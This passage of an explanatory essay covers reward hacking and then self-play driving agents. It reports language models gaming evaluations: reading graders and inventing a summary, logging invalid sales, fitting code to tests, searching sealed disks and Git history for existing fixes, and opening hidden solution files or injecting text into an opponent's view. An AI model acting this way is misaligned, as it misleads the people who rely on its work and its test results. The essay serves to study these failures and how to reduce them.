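A designer may hope to leave things out in a way that no agent could exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), ask when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

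If the proxy reward and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, switching from one policy to the other can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. Leaving out details can therefore be safe when together they matter no more than the least important detail the reward includes.

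This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time, another always cleans the kitchen, and neither does anything else. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but the owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A stochastic policy is one that gives each action a probability. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The reason is that the return is a weighted sum,

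$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F_\pi(s,a),$$

where $F_\pi(s,a)$ measures how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. One can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward as a direction in which the return increases. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step goes uphill for one and downhill for the other. Among all stochastic policies there is always room to take it.

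Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the same theorem applies to the policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies. It doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as the fully deterministic ones in an environment with finitely many states and actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that for such a set, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result by requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on a single line.

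That paper also extends the argument to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality, with the same reward in both. An agent trained to drive a simulated car could therefore fail in this way even if its reward were perfect. Exploitability is also essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, and restricting the set to a finite list does not prevent it in general. A designer can get a guarantee only by ignoring losses below some threshold and limiting how far ahead the agent plans. The proof includes a method for converting any case of an exploitable simulator into a case of a hackable reward.

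These theorems establish that a reversal exists somewhere, but not that training will lead to it or that it will matter. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and describe their definition as arguably too strict. A proxy is hackable by this definition even if its only error is to swap the ranking of two terrible drivers. A proxy is also hackable if it undervalues some brilliant behaviour that the agent would never have discovered, and they give the example of an agent that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

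*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers only proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy. This is closer to what a designer wants to know. If the courteous taxi at $s = 2$ is the reference, maximising speed lowers the true value from 4.24 to 3.16. A proxy whose only error is to rank two terrible drivers in the wrong order would not count as hackable. Experiments are needed to show whether trained agents do worse in practice.

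### From anecdotes to experiments

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) described an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

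*Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post by Victoria Krakovna, gathers similar stories from several places into a master list. It covers learning agents and evolutionary algorithms, but includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. Skalse and colleagues mention two typical cases. A robot meant to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and earned the learned reward without grasping anything. An electronic circuit evolved to produce its own oscillation instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The list is good evidence that gaming takes many forms, but it can't show how often gaming happens, because it leaves out the agents that behaved as intended.

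*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested this more systematically by training agents on a proxy and scoring them with the true reward. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

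The clearest case is a simulated motorway where cars join from a slip road. The true reward is based on average commuting time, but the agent is trained on a proxy based on average speed. The agent controls the acceleration of the automated cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the cars already on the motorway. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with large networks stopped the automated cars on the slip road and never let them join.

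In an invented example, if 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second while the agent's car stands still, the average speed is 28.6. If the agent merges and everyone slows to 25, the average is 25, so the agent gets a higher reward by leaving its passenger stranded. The other drivers contribute to this result by braking for a merging car, as people do. Their reactions reached the agent through the reward, but moved its behaviour away from what people want.

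The sudden shifts make this hard to predict, because someone who tested a series of small networks would have seen the cars merge every time. More capable agents also did worse in other ways. When the traffic agent could choose its acceleration more precisely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as in the taxi example.

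The kind of fault also seemed to matter, though eight cases are too few to be sure. As the networks grew, true reward fell with one of the four proxies that used the right quantities with the wrong weights, and with three of the four that measured the wrong quantity. One of those three is open to dispute, because whether its reward was misspecified depends on the patient's priorities. The insulin agent minimised a medically accepted measure of risk, but the researchers scored it by cost, reasoning that a poorer patient might care more about the bill.

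In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward usually moved together, but some agents still gamed the proxy. A designer therefore can't rule out gaming just by checking that the two are correlated. The correlation was weaker for trained agents than for those at the start of training, but still high. The exception was the motorway case with average speed, where the correlation was negative.

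The researchers also tried to detect gaming without using the true reward. They tested three detectors, which compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable and flagged large differences. They scored each detector by how often it gave a bad agent a higher warning score than a good one, so guessing would get 50%. The detectors got 53%, 55% and 71% on the motorway case with average speed. Each did better on some other tasks, and the highest score overall was 89%, but each also fell below 60% on at least one task.

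The researchers designed the proxies to be faulty, so five cases out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The theorems leave open whether ordinary training leads agents to harmful reversals. In these experiments it did, and some of the reversals were ones that smaller agents never reached. The same has happened among competing agents. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, the hiders learned to run out of the play area.

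### Measuring gaming in language models

By 2026, most of the new measurements concerned large language models. Developers train these models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The reward is again a proxy, because code can pass the tests without being correct. Models trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering are called reasoning models. They can do far more than a simulated car, so they are useful for testing what happens as agents improve.

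In May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues introduced eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, a customer service assistant has to give every customer a link for rating it, and the test is whether it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and the grading program checks only that every answer has the right format. One model read the grading program and then made up a summary of the missing article. The other settings include a sales quota that the model can reach only by logging invalid sales, and programming problems in which one of the tests expects a wrong output.

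A test of this kind needs a way to recognise gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides one by planting opportunities to cheat. Models play text games such as Wordle and Battleship with access to a simulated file system, which contains a hidden file with the solution, or game code with a bug. In two-player games, the model can find its opponent's instructions, or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent sees. A program records each time a model uses one of these, so nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour afterwards. This makes the count reliable but somewhat broad, because opening the hidden file counts as a hack even if the model doesn't use the answer.

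In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested coding agents on a more realistic task, fixing 20 problems in three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The real fixes already existed elsewhere, so Gui removed all later versions from each project's history and blocked internet access. Eight models, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, tried each problem three times. Gui then looked for attempts to find the existing fixes and graded them by how far they went. The grades ranged from trying to read later versions of the project, to searching the raw storage of Git, the program that keeps the history, to searching the whole disk.

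Nearly every model made such attempts. On a problem in Linux's networking code, a DeepSeek model guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied project. It searched the stored history, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to the task. A GLM model remembered that a fix existed, failed to download it, and then worked out a solution by analysing the code. Gui counts the search as gaming because the agent's job was to derive the fix from the project as it stood before the fix, though a user who only wants a working program might be pleased with an existing one.

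### Training, difficulty and shortcuts

The best evidence about the effect of training comes from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs in which reinforcement learning had turned the first model into the second. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was for OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate the output of reasoning models. The next smallest was 56%. On average across the models, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This fits the training, which included a lot of code.

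Part of the rise may come from greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Models may also have earned reward for particular exploits in training and kept using them in new settings, or training may have taught a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. The researchers could not tell these two explanations apart because they had no access to the training of most of the leading models. The evidence is more direct for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a report by its developer, Anthropic, that the model wrote code to fit particular tests at least partly because this had earned reward in training. Gui believes that coding models learn their shortcuts in training environments where the answer leaks, but infers this from their behaviour.

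Letting a model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. Two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a great deal of it, so more reasoning does not always produce more gaming.

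Task difficulty had a clearer effect. Roth and colleagues tested five models on three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. They made Wordle harder, for instance, by allowing fewer guesses. For most models and puzzles, gaming rose steadily with difficulty. In Gui's study, the two problems on which no model looked for the answer were among the easiest. One was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice.

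This can be reconciled with the traffic experiments, where gaming increased as agents became more capable, if a model chooses whichever route seems more likely to earn the reward. Suppose honest work succeeds with probability $p$ and a shortcut with probability $q$. A harder task lowers $p$. Greater ability raises $p$, but it can also raise $q$ from zero by making a new shortcut possible, as when a larger network learned to stop the cars on the slip road. So we can't safely assume that more capable agents will stop gaming because they no longer need to.

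Shortcuts also tend to recur. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The models often played several games before they first opened the hidden file. Once a model had done so, it almost always did it again in later games, even though it wasn't being trained during the session.

### Which models game least, and what reduces it

Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games, with five runs of three games in each. On average, 17.2% of runs included at least one hack. The table shows some of the models.

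| Model | Opened hidden solution | Exploited bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text for opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| gemma-4-31b-it | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| glm-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| grok-4.1-fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

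With so few runs, the differences among the top three mean little. A low hacking rate may also have different causes. Gemma won only 39.6% of the games in which it didn't hack, the lowest share of any model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3%, the highest. The averages also hide large differences between hacks. Gemini exploited the bug less than any other model but was one of the most likely to read its opponent's instructions.

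Some of the ranking holds across the studies. In the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Grok 4 gamed most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed least. In Gui's study, Claude Opus 4.8 produced a single hit, for listing the software packages on the machine, which Gui considers ordinary engineering because the task was to repair a fault in how a program is built. Gui does not rank the other models, and could not test OpenAI's GPT models because they did not work with the software that ran the agents. Still, models given the same opportunities behaved very differently. An incomplete reward makes gaming possible, but how much occurs also depends on how developers trained the model.

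Telling a model not to cheat helps. Roth and colleagues compared instructions that gave only the rules of the game, instructions to follow the rules strictly, and instructions that explicitly forbade hacking. Gaming fell as the instructions became stricter but never reached zero overall. Pressure had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less when told that a losing model would be replaced. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that naming the specific exploit and forbidding it reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a low rate to begin with. This instruction nearly eliminated invalid sales but made much less difference on programming problems with a faulty test.

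A model may also game less if it has an acceptable way to fail. When the instructions allowed models to skip a task they could not do, the rate of made-up answers to the task with the empty file fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. This permission worked less well on the programming problems. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, it greatly reduced gaming by the models from OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, but left the other models' gaming unchanged or slightly higher.

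Developers can also cut off access to existing solutions. Gui cites a report by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, that one leading model had found the existing fix for most of the problems it appeared to solve. Its score fell substantially once the company blocked access to the project history and the web. Sealing the environment makes the score more accurate, but it doesn't always stop the searching. Gui's own environment was sealed, and the models still searched it.

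All these measures work best when somebody already knows the exploit. The researchers planted or chose the opportunities in advance, so they knew what to forbid. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to do less in real use, where nobody has a full list of exploits. A designer who forbids each exploit after seeing it is fixing omissions only after they cause trouble, like one who adds a reward term for puddles after a complaint from the bus stop.

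## What can other agents tell a learner that its reward does not?

A designer working alone has to foresee each exploit or wait for an agent to find it. Other agents could do part of this work, because they create situations the designer never imagined and can make bad behaviour less rewarding. But if they all learned from the same written reward, they cannot supply the information about people's wishes that it leaves out.

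### Situations that nobody designed

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and once a learner finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. The board and the aim are the same, so the extra difficulty comes from the opponent.

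An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. Suppose a simulated taxi learns to merge by pushing into small gaps. The cars behind learn to close the gaps, so pushing stops working and the taxi has to learn to match their speed instead. The taxi keeps doing what has worked best, but it doesn't need to experiment on purpose because the other cars keep changing what works. In self-play, the opponents improve along with the learner, so they are rarely much too strong or too weak for it.

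*Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) recommends this approach for driving. The other cars in most simulators follow simple scripts or repeat recorded trajectories, so a car in training gets little practice with drivers who respond to it. The paper connects this to the excessive caution of automated cars on real roads, and cites such caution as the cause of 86% of the crashes involving automated cars in California in 2018. The 86% combines crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car from behind (57%) or sideswiped it (29%). Some of those drivers may not have been looking, so the share caused by caution is probably lower.

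An autocurriculum can also repeat itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a population learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, and meets the same three challenges forever. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play programs usually train against a large and varied set of their own earlier versions, so that old weaknesses don't return. Yang and colleagues add that the best-known successes came from zero-sum games, while in driving, cooperation outweighs competition. How to produce a useful autocurriculum for driving was still an open problem when they wrote.

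However many new situations the taxi encounters, it applies the same reward in each one. After a thousand different bus stops, it would be better at passing them quickly, but its reward would still not penalize soaking people.

### Learning what makes people angry

Other agents can also retaliate, like the soaked pedestrians who step into the road and delay the taxi. An agent does better if it can predict what will upset them. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) tested whether an agent learns this without being instructed to. In a small simulated world, the agent earned reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it took too many, a simulated human became angry and started taking them away. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but running the fence reduced its reward at every step, so the best policy was to switch it on just before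 the human lost patience.

Wichers then used 50 labelled examples to train a second network to predict, from the agent's internal activity, whether the human was content. This network scored 0.93, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. When the agent lost nothing by angering the human, the score was 0.79, about the same as for a network given only the image of the scene. The agent had therefore learned about the human's preferences because its reward depended on them, but it used this knowledge to time the fence.

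Wichers proposes correcting the agent's reward by extracting this knowledge and using it as the new reward. The experiment did not reach that step. The extraction also needs somebody to label the examples, because the agent's network can represent anger without marking it as bad. The simulated human became angry only because Wichers programmed it to.

### An argument about information

Suppose nobody programs any such reactions. A designer puts several untrained cars into a simulator, gives them all the same written reward and lets them learn together. Call the written reward $R$ and the simulator $E$. Training also uses random seeds, $Z$, which are numbers that fix its chance elements, such as the starting values of each network. If the learning algorithm stays the same, these three things determine everything the trained cars do:

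$$B = f(R, E, Z).$$

The behaviour $B$ includes how the cars treat one another, such as when they give way, block a junction or sound a horn. Let $R^*$ be the true objective. The seeds have nothing to do with what anyone wants, so

$$I(R^*; B \mid R, E) \;\leq\; I(R^*; Z \mid R, E) = 0.$$

The first step holds because $B$ depends only on $Z$ once $R$ and $E$ are fixed. The second holds because the seeds are independent of the designer's wishes, the reward and the simulator. So someone who has the reward and the simulator, and can work out what follows from them, learns nothing more about people's wishes by studying the trained cars.

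Two designers could write the same reward for the same simulator because both forgot about puddles, even though one would hate to see the queue soaked and the other wouldn't care. If they also used the same seeds, they would get identical cars, and watching those cars could never reveal which designer had trained them.

This is a short derivation for the driving case, not a published theorem. It applies the data processing inequality, a standard result that also limits what an agent can extract from a designer's message. The nearest published argument is in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026), which concerns language models that train on their own output. Without an outside signal, such a model's information about its task can't increase from one round to the next. Random sampling makes the output more varied but adds no information about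 which of it is right. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit for models that write their own questions and then answer them.

Li and colleagues trained a model in such a loop to judge whether answers met a user's requirements. The model had to infer the requirements itself, and each new version learned from the previous version's judgements. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them in every round until it rejected nearly all of them.

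Self-taught cars don't have to deteriorate like this, because $R$ stays fixed while they learn. In Li and colleagues' terms, a fixed reward is an outside signal, like a program that checks proofs, and the cars can keep improving by its standard for billions of steps. The limit applies only to whatever $R$ and $E$ leave out. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) gives the same warning about closed systems in general, and uses self-play as a typical example. The person whose opinion matters is outside the system, so the learner's feedback has to come from a proxy inside it. Schaul writes that in reinforcement learning, "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself".

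### Human choices inside the simulator

The derivation treats $E$ as given, but $E$ may contain a good deal of information about people, because people decided where to put the zebra crossings, traffic lights and bus shelters. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how a learner could use such traces. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, which suggests that she has taken care to avoid it. The algorithm considers various rewards that Alice might have had, simulates what she would have done under each, and favours those that make the present state of the room likely. It then adds the inferred reward to the written one.

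The robot that used this algorithm walked around the vase, while a robot that followed only the written reward broke it. Both had the same evidence from the room, but only the first was designed to use it. The method assumes that the robot knows how its world works and which features of it might matter. It failed when the vase stood where Alice had no reason to go, because the vase would have stayed intact there whether or not anyone cared about it.

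A driving simulator can pass on human choices even to a learner that infers nothing from them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, build each nine-second scene from recordings of real traffic, which supply the road map and every road user's starting position and destination. A car that starts in the correct lane, facing the right way, already follows part of a driving convention, and crossing to the other side would usually slow it down. But Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may still learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

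If self-taught cars keep to the correct side of the road, an experimenter therefore has to check where they started. If they started on that side because their positions were taken from recordings of human drivers, the other cars may have contributed nothing to the result.

### What a designer can learn by watching

The derivation also assumes unlimited computing power. With that, someone could work out every good chess opening from the rules. People can't do this, which is why they learned so much from AlphaZero, a program that trained on the rules alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the usual measures of information don't account for this limit, and proposes to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

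A reward function can surprise its designer in the same way. Suppose a hundred simulated taxis with the same reward learn to wait across a junction, because each saves a few seconds by being first when the traffic clears. The designer may never have guessed that the reward favoured this, and a simulation with a single taxi would not have revealed it. The designer has now learned something important about $R$. The taxis' behaviour doesn't show whether people mind a blocked junction, but the designer already knew that they do.

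If the designer then adds a penalty for blocking junctions, the designer puts new information about people's wishes into the reward. One decision can convey only a limited amount of information. A designer who picks the best of eight versions of the reward conveys at most three bits, since $\log_2 8 = 3$. Similarly, if the designer trains 20 cars with different seeds and keeps one, the seed of that car is no longer independent of what people want, and the choice can convey up to about 4.3 bits. Li and colleagues describe successful training in general as a combination of this kind, in which chance produces the candidates and an outside signal selects among them.

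Other learning agents help here by producing a wider range of behaviour for the designer to examine. The designer still has to notice the problem, and the simulator has to be able to produce it. For example, adding more taxis will not reveal that they splash people in a queue if the simulator has no puddles.

### Why self-play is enough for chess

The self-taught chess and Go programs beat people without any information about how people play. They didn't need it because no opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game. To see why, let $v$ be the first player's average payoff at equilibrium, which is the same for every equilibrium of the game. The first player's equilibrium policy guarantees an average of at least $v$ against any opponent, and the second player's equilibrium policy ensures that the first player averages no more than $v$.

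Suppose one training run produces the equilibrium policies $a$ and $b$, and a separate run produces $a'$ and $b'$. If $a$ plays against $b'$, which it never trained against, it gets at least $v$ because of its own guarantee and at most $v$ because of its opponent's. Both policies therefore do as well as if they had trained together. If a person replaces $b'$ and plays badly, $a$ still gets at least $v$, and often more.

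When the players share a payoff, a person's mistake lowers it for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) points out that the loss is especially large if the agent didn't anticipate the mistake, and an agent that has trained only with copies of itself has little reason to. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which studies a board game that mixes alliance and rivalry, adds that infinite computing power and memory would not solve the problem. Its clearest example is that agents inventing their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained.

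### Two cars on a narrow road

A game in which two drivers meet head-on and each moves left or right shows how much information is missing from the reward. In this version, each car loses a point if they collide.

| | Other car goes left | Other car goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **This car goes left** | +1 | −1 |
| **This car goes right** | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a share $p$ of the cars in training go left. Going left then earns an average reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, and going right earns $1 - 2p$. If $p$ is slightly above one half, going left earns more, so more cars learn to do it and $p$ rises further. If $p$ starts slightly below one half, it falls. The random seeds determine which side first gets the majority. Because the game is symmetric between left and right, half of all training runs end with every car on the left and the other half with every car on the right.

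Every run finishes with a perfect score of +1 per meeting. In a country where people keep right, the cars from half the runs still score +1 and the others score −1. The average is 0, which a car could match by choosing a side at random at every meeting. Neither the training score nor further training with the same partners would reveal the problem.

Lerer and Peysakhovich observed this split in a richer game, in which ten simulated cars moved around a grid and could see only the traffic nearby. Each car got 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another car. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and a car that was placed in a group with the opposite convention earned less. Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave learners two observed actions from each of the ten cars in the group they were going to join. These 20 examples were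 enough to guide self-play to the group's convention, but too few to teach a car to drive by imitation alone.

Real traffic has many conventions. In Pittsburgh, Yang and colleagues report, a few cars customarily turn left in front of oncoming traffic when the light goes green, while elsewhere drivers wait for the end of the green phase. Suppose there are ten conventions, each with two equally good versions, and self-play picks a version of each independently and at random. A training run then matches all ten local conventions with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about once in 1,024 runs. But a local resident could identify all ten by answering ten yes-or-no questions, which is ten bits of information.

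Real conventions are more complicated than this, since some depend on others and many have more than two versions. In another game used by Lerer and Peysakhovich, a speaker has to name one of three landmarks using any of 20 symbols. There are $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so 13 bits are enough to identify which assignment is in use. Recordings of people are less efficient than direct answers, because a convention appears in them only when a situation calls for it. Even so, Cornelisse and colleagues found that 30 minutes of human driving markedly improved how well self-taught cars fitted in with recorded traffic.

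A car that keeps left in a country where people drive on the right loses points as soon as it meets local drivers, so it could in principle learn the convention from its existing reward, though it would have some collisions first. It could not learn to slow down for the puddle this way unless people retaliated.

### Partners who reveal their own habits

Some researchers have tried to train agents to work with people without using any human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) trains several self-play agents that differ only in their random seeds, then trains another agent to work with all of them in a cooking game. Bakhtin and colleagues say this kind of work has had some success in simplified settings, but note that nobody had shown it to be competitive with humans in large collaborative environments.

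Seeds contain no information about people, but the final agent gets that information later, from its partner, so the success is consistent with the information argument. If the agent trains with some cars that keep left and others that keep right, it can learn to observe which side a new partner keeps to and then do the same. In ten meetings with one driver, it would score 0 on average in the first and +1 in each of the other nine, for an average of 0.9. On a real road, a wrong guess at the first meeting would cause a crash, so the car would need a safer way to find out, such as watching other traffic before joining it.

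*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) extends the method to partners who can also adapt. An agent that has trained only with stubborn partners learns to give in to every partner, even one that would have switched to a better convention. *ConventionPlay* therefore also trains the agent with partners that can follow some conventions but not others. The agent learns to find out what its partner can do, to steer it towards the best convention both can follow, and to defer when the partner can't change. It did better than earlier methods against partners that could follow several conventions.

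But "best" here means best by the players' shared reward. If that reward leaves out the people at the bus stop, two adaptable cars may coordinate on a convention that soaks those people. The training partners also come from self-play, so the agent may get no practice with a human convention that no training run produced.

### How outside information gets in

For a signal $S$ to supply what the reward and simulator lack, it must satisfy

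$$I(R^*; S \mid R, E) > 0,$$

which adapts to driving the condition that Li and colleagues give for language models. It must also affect what the agent does, unlike the knowledge of anger that only helped Wichers's agent to time its fence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a common way to describe such signals when they come from people. Each one is a choice from a set of options, and it is informative because the person could have chosen differently.

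A driver demonstrating a manoeuvre chooses from a huge number of possible trajectories, so one recording can carry many bits of information, including some that no designer thought to ask for. For example, if most drivers slow down for a puddle, the recordings will show it. But they will also show drivers who don't slow down, and a learner can't tell from the recordings alone which habits people approve of.

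Approval and punishment carry less information each time, at most one bit if the only options are +1 and −1. But people can give them in the cases the reward does not cover, and both the designer and the person with wet shoes can do so. They help only if whoever gives them knows something the reward leaves out. Leibo and colleagues describe simulated agents that learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource, which could protect the resource for the whole group. If every car in a simulator learned from the same $R$, however, a car sounds its horn at another because this helps it earn $R$, and the horn is part of $B$ like everything else.

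Rivals can help by looking for faults. A rival that gains when the taxi loses has a reason to find the puddle and show it to a judge, who might otherwise never have noticed it. The rival doesn't need to know whether people mind being soaked, because the judge can decide that. The judge therefore has to get its standards from somewhere other than the rivals. If it is a model that keeps learning from their output, its standards can drift along with them, and it is then no longer an independent check.

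## Do road rules emerge when simulated drivers learn together?

Simulated cars that learn together from one written reward cannot learn anything about what people want that isn't in the reward or the simulator. But many road rules also help a driver arrive quickly and safely, so cars might learn to follow them even if the reward doesn't mention them. Researchers have tested this with a very short reward, with far more simulated driving than anyone had tried before, and on the map of a real city.

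### Traffic lights without colours

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars to reach a destination quickly without hitting anything. At each step $t$, car $i$ receives

$$r_{i,t} = \mathbb{1}[\text{arrives}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{collides}] - \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{\lVert a_{i,t} - a_{i,t-1}\rVert}{a_{\max}} - \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{d_{i,t}}{d_{i,0}}.$$

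The car gains a point for arriving and loses one for colliding, which also ends its run. The third term discourages sudden changes in its action $a$. In the last term, $d_{i,t}$ is the distance still to go, $d_{i,0}$ is the distance at the start and $T$ is the length of the episode, so a car that never moved would lose one point in total. The formula has no term for lights, lanes or right of way. When two cars collide, both lose a point, whoever was to blame.

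Even this short reward can make waiting worthwhile. Suppose a car halfway to its destination waits for a tenth of the episode, which lowers its score by about 0.05 points. A collision would lower its score by about 2, because the car would lose one point and miss the point for arriving. Waiting therefore raises the car's expected score if it reduces the chance of a collision by more than about 2.5 percentage points, and a rule for when to wait can benefit all the cars.

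The cars sensed their surroundings with a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object along each of many rays, up to 50 m away. The researchers deleted a random share of the rays at every step to imitate poor vision. A car facing a traffic light also received the number 0, 0.5 or 1, with no indication of what it meant.

At a four-way intersection, the cars learned to take turns by stopping for some of these numbers and going for others. A lone car had no reason to do this, since there were no other cars to hit. Violations became less frequent as Pal and colleagues added cars. They also became less frequent as the sensors got worse, because a car that sees well can often judge that it is safe to cross on red. After training, the researchers watched the cars and labelled the numbers red, yellow and green to match how human drivers behave.

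Signals were one of seven behaviours that the researchers looked for.

| Behaviour | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| Stopping at signals | Obeyed more often with more cars and noisier sensors |
| Keeping to lanes | Eight cars at an intersection formed two lanes on the right-hand side |
| First come, first served at junctions | Followed this order about 85% of the time |
| Signalling | Sent the car behind a one-bit message, which revealed more about their heading as sensor noise rose |
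| Fast and slow lanes | Faster cars settled on the right and slower ones on the left |
| Safe following distance | Kept it about 98.5% of the time |
| Slowing near a crosswalk | Mostly stayed more than 6 m from pedestrians |

Lanes also depended on traffic density and sensor noise. When there were few cars, they circled the intersection as if it were a roundabout, and lanes appeared only when there were more. The cars kept to their lanes more consistently when the sensors lost 25% or 50% of their rays, but training went badly when they lost 75%. Noise seems to make a shared rule useful, but only if the cars can still detect enough of their surroundings to learn one.

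Some of these results are weaker than they look. A car that reaches a junction first will often leave first even if nobody gives way, so 85% means little without a comparison. The safe distance depends on how fast one car is closing on another, so two cars at the same speed pass the test however small the gap. Human drivers passed it 99.6% of the time. A car that hit a pedestrian lost a point and its run ended, so slowing near the crosswalk was in its own interest. The cars also used the right lane as the fast lane, whereas slower traffic keeps right in most countries that drive on the right.

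The cars also had more help with cooperation than human drivers get. They all shared one policy, and the stated aim of training was to maximise the sum of their returns. During training, the network that estimated returns received every car's observations.

### One network, many drivers

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tried self-play on a much larger scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. In under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. They trained on variants of eight synthetic maps, without any recordings of human drivers.

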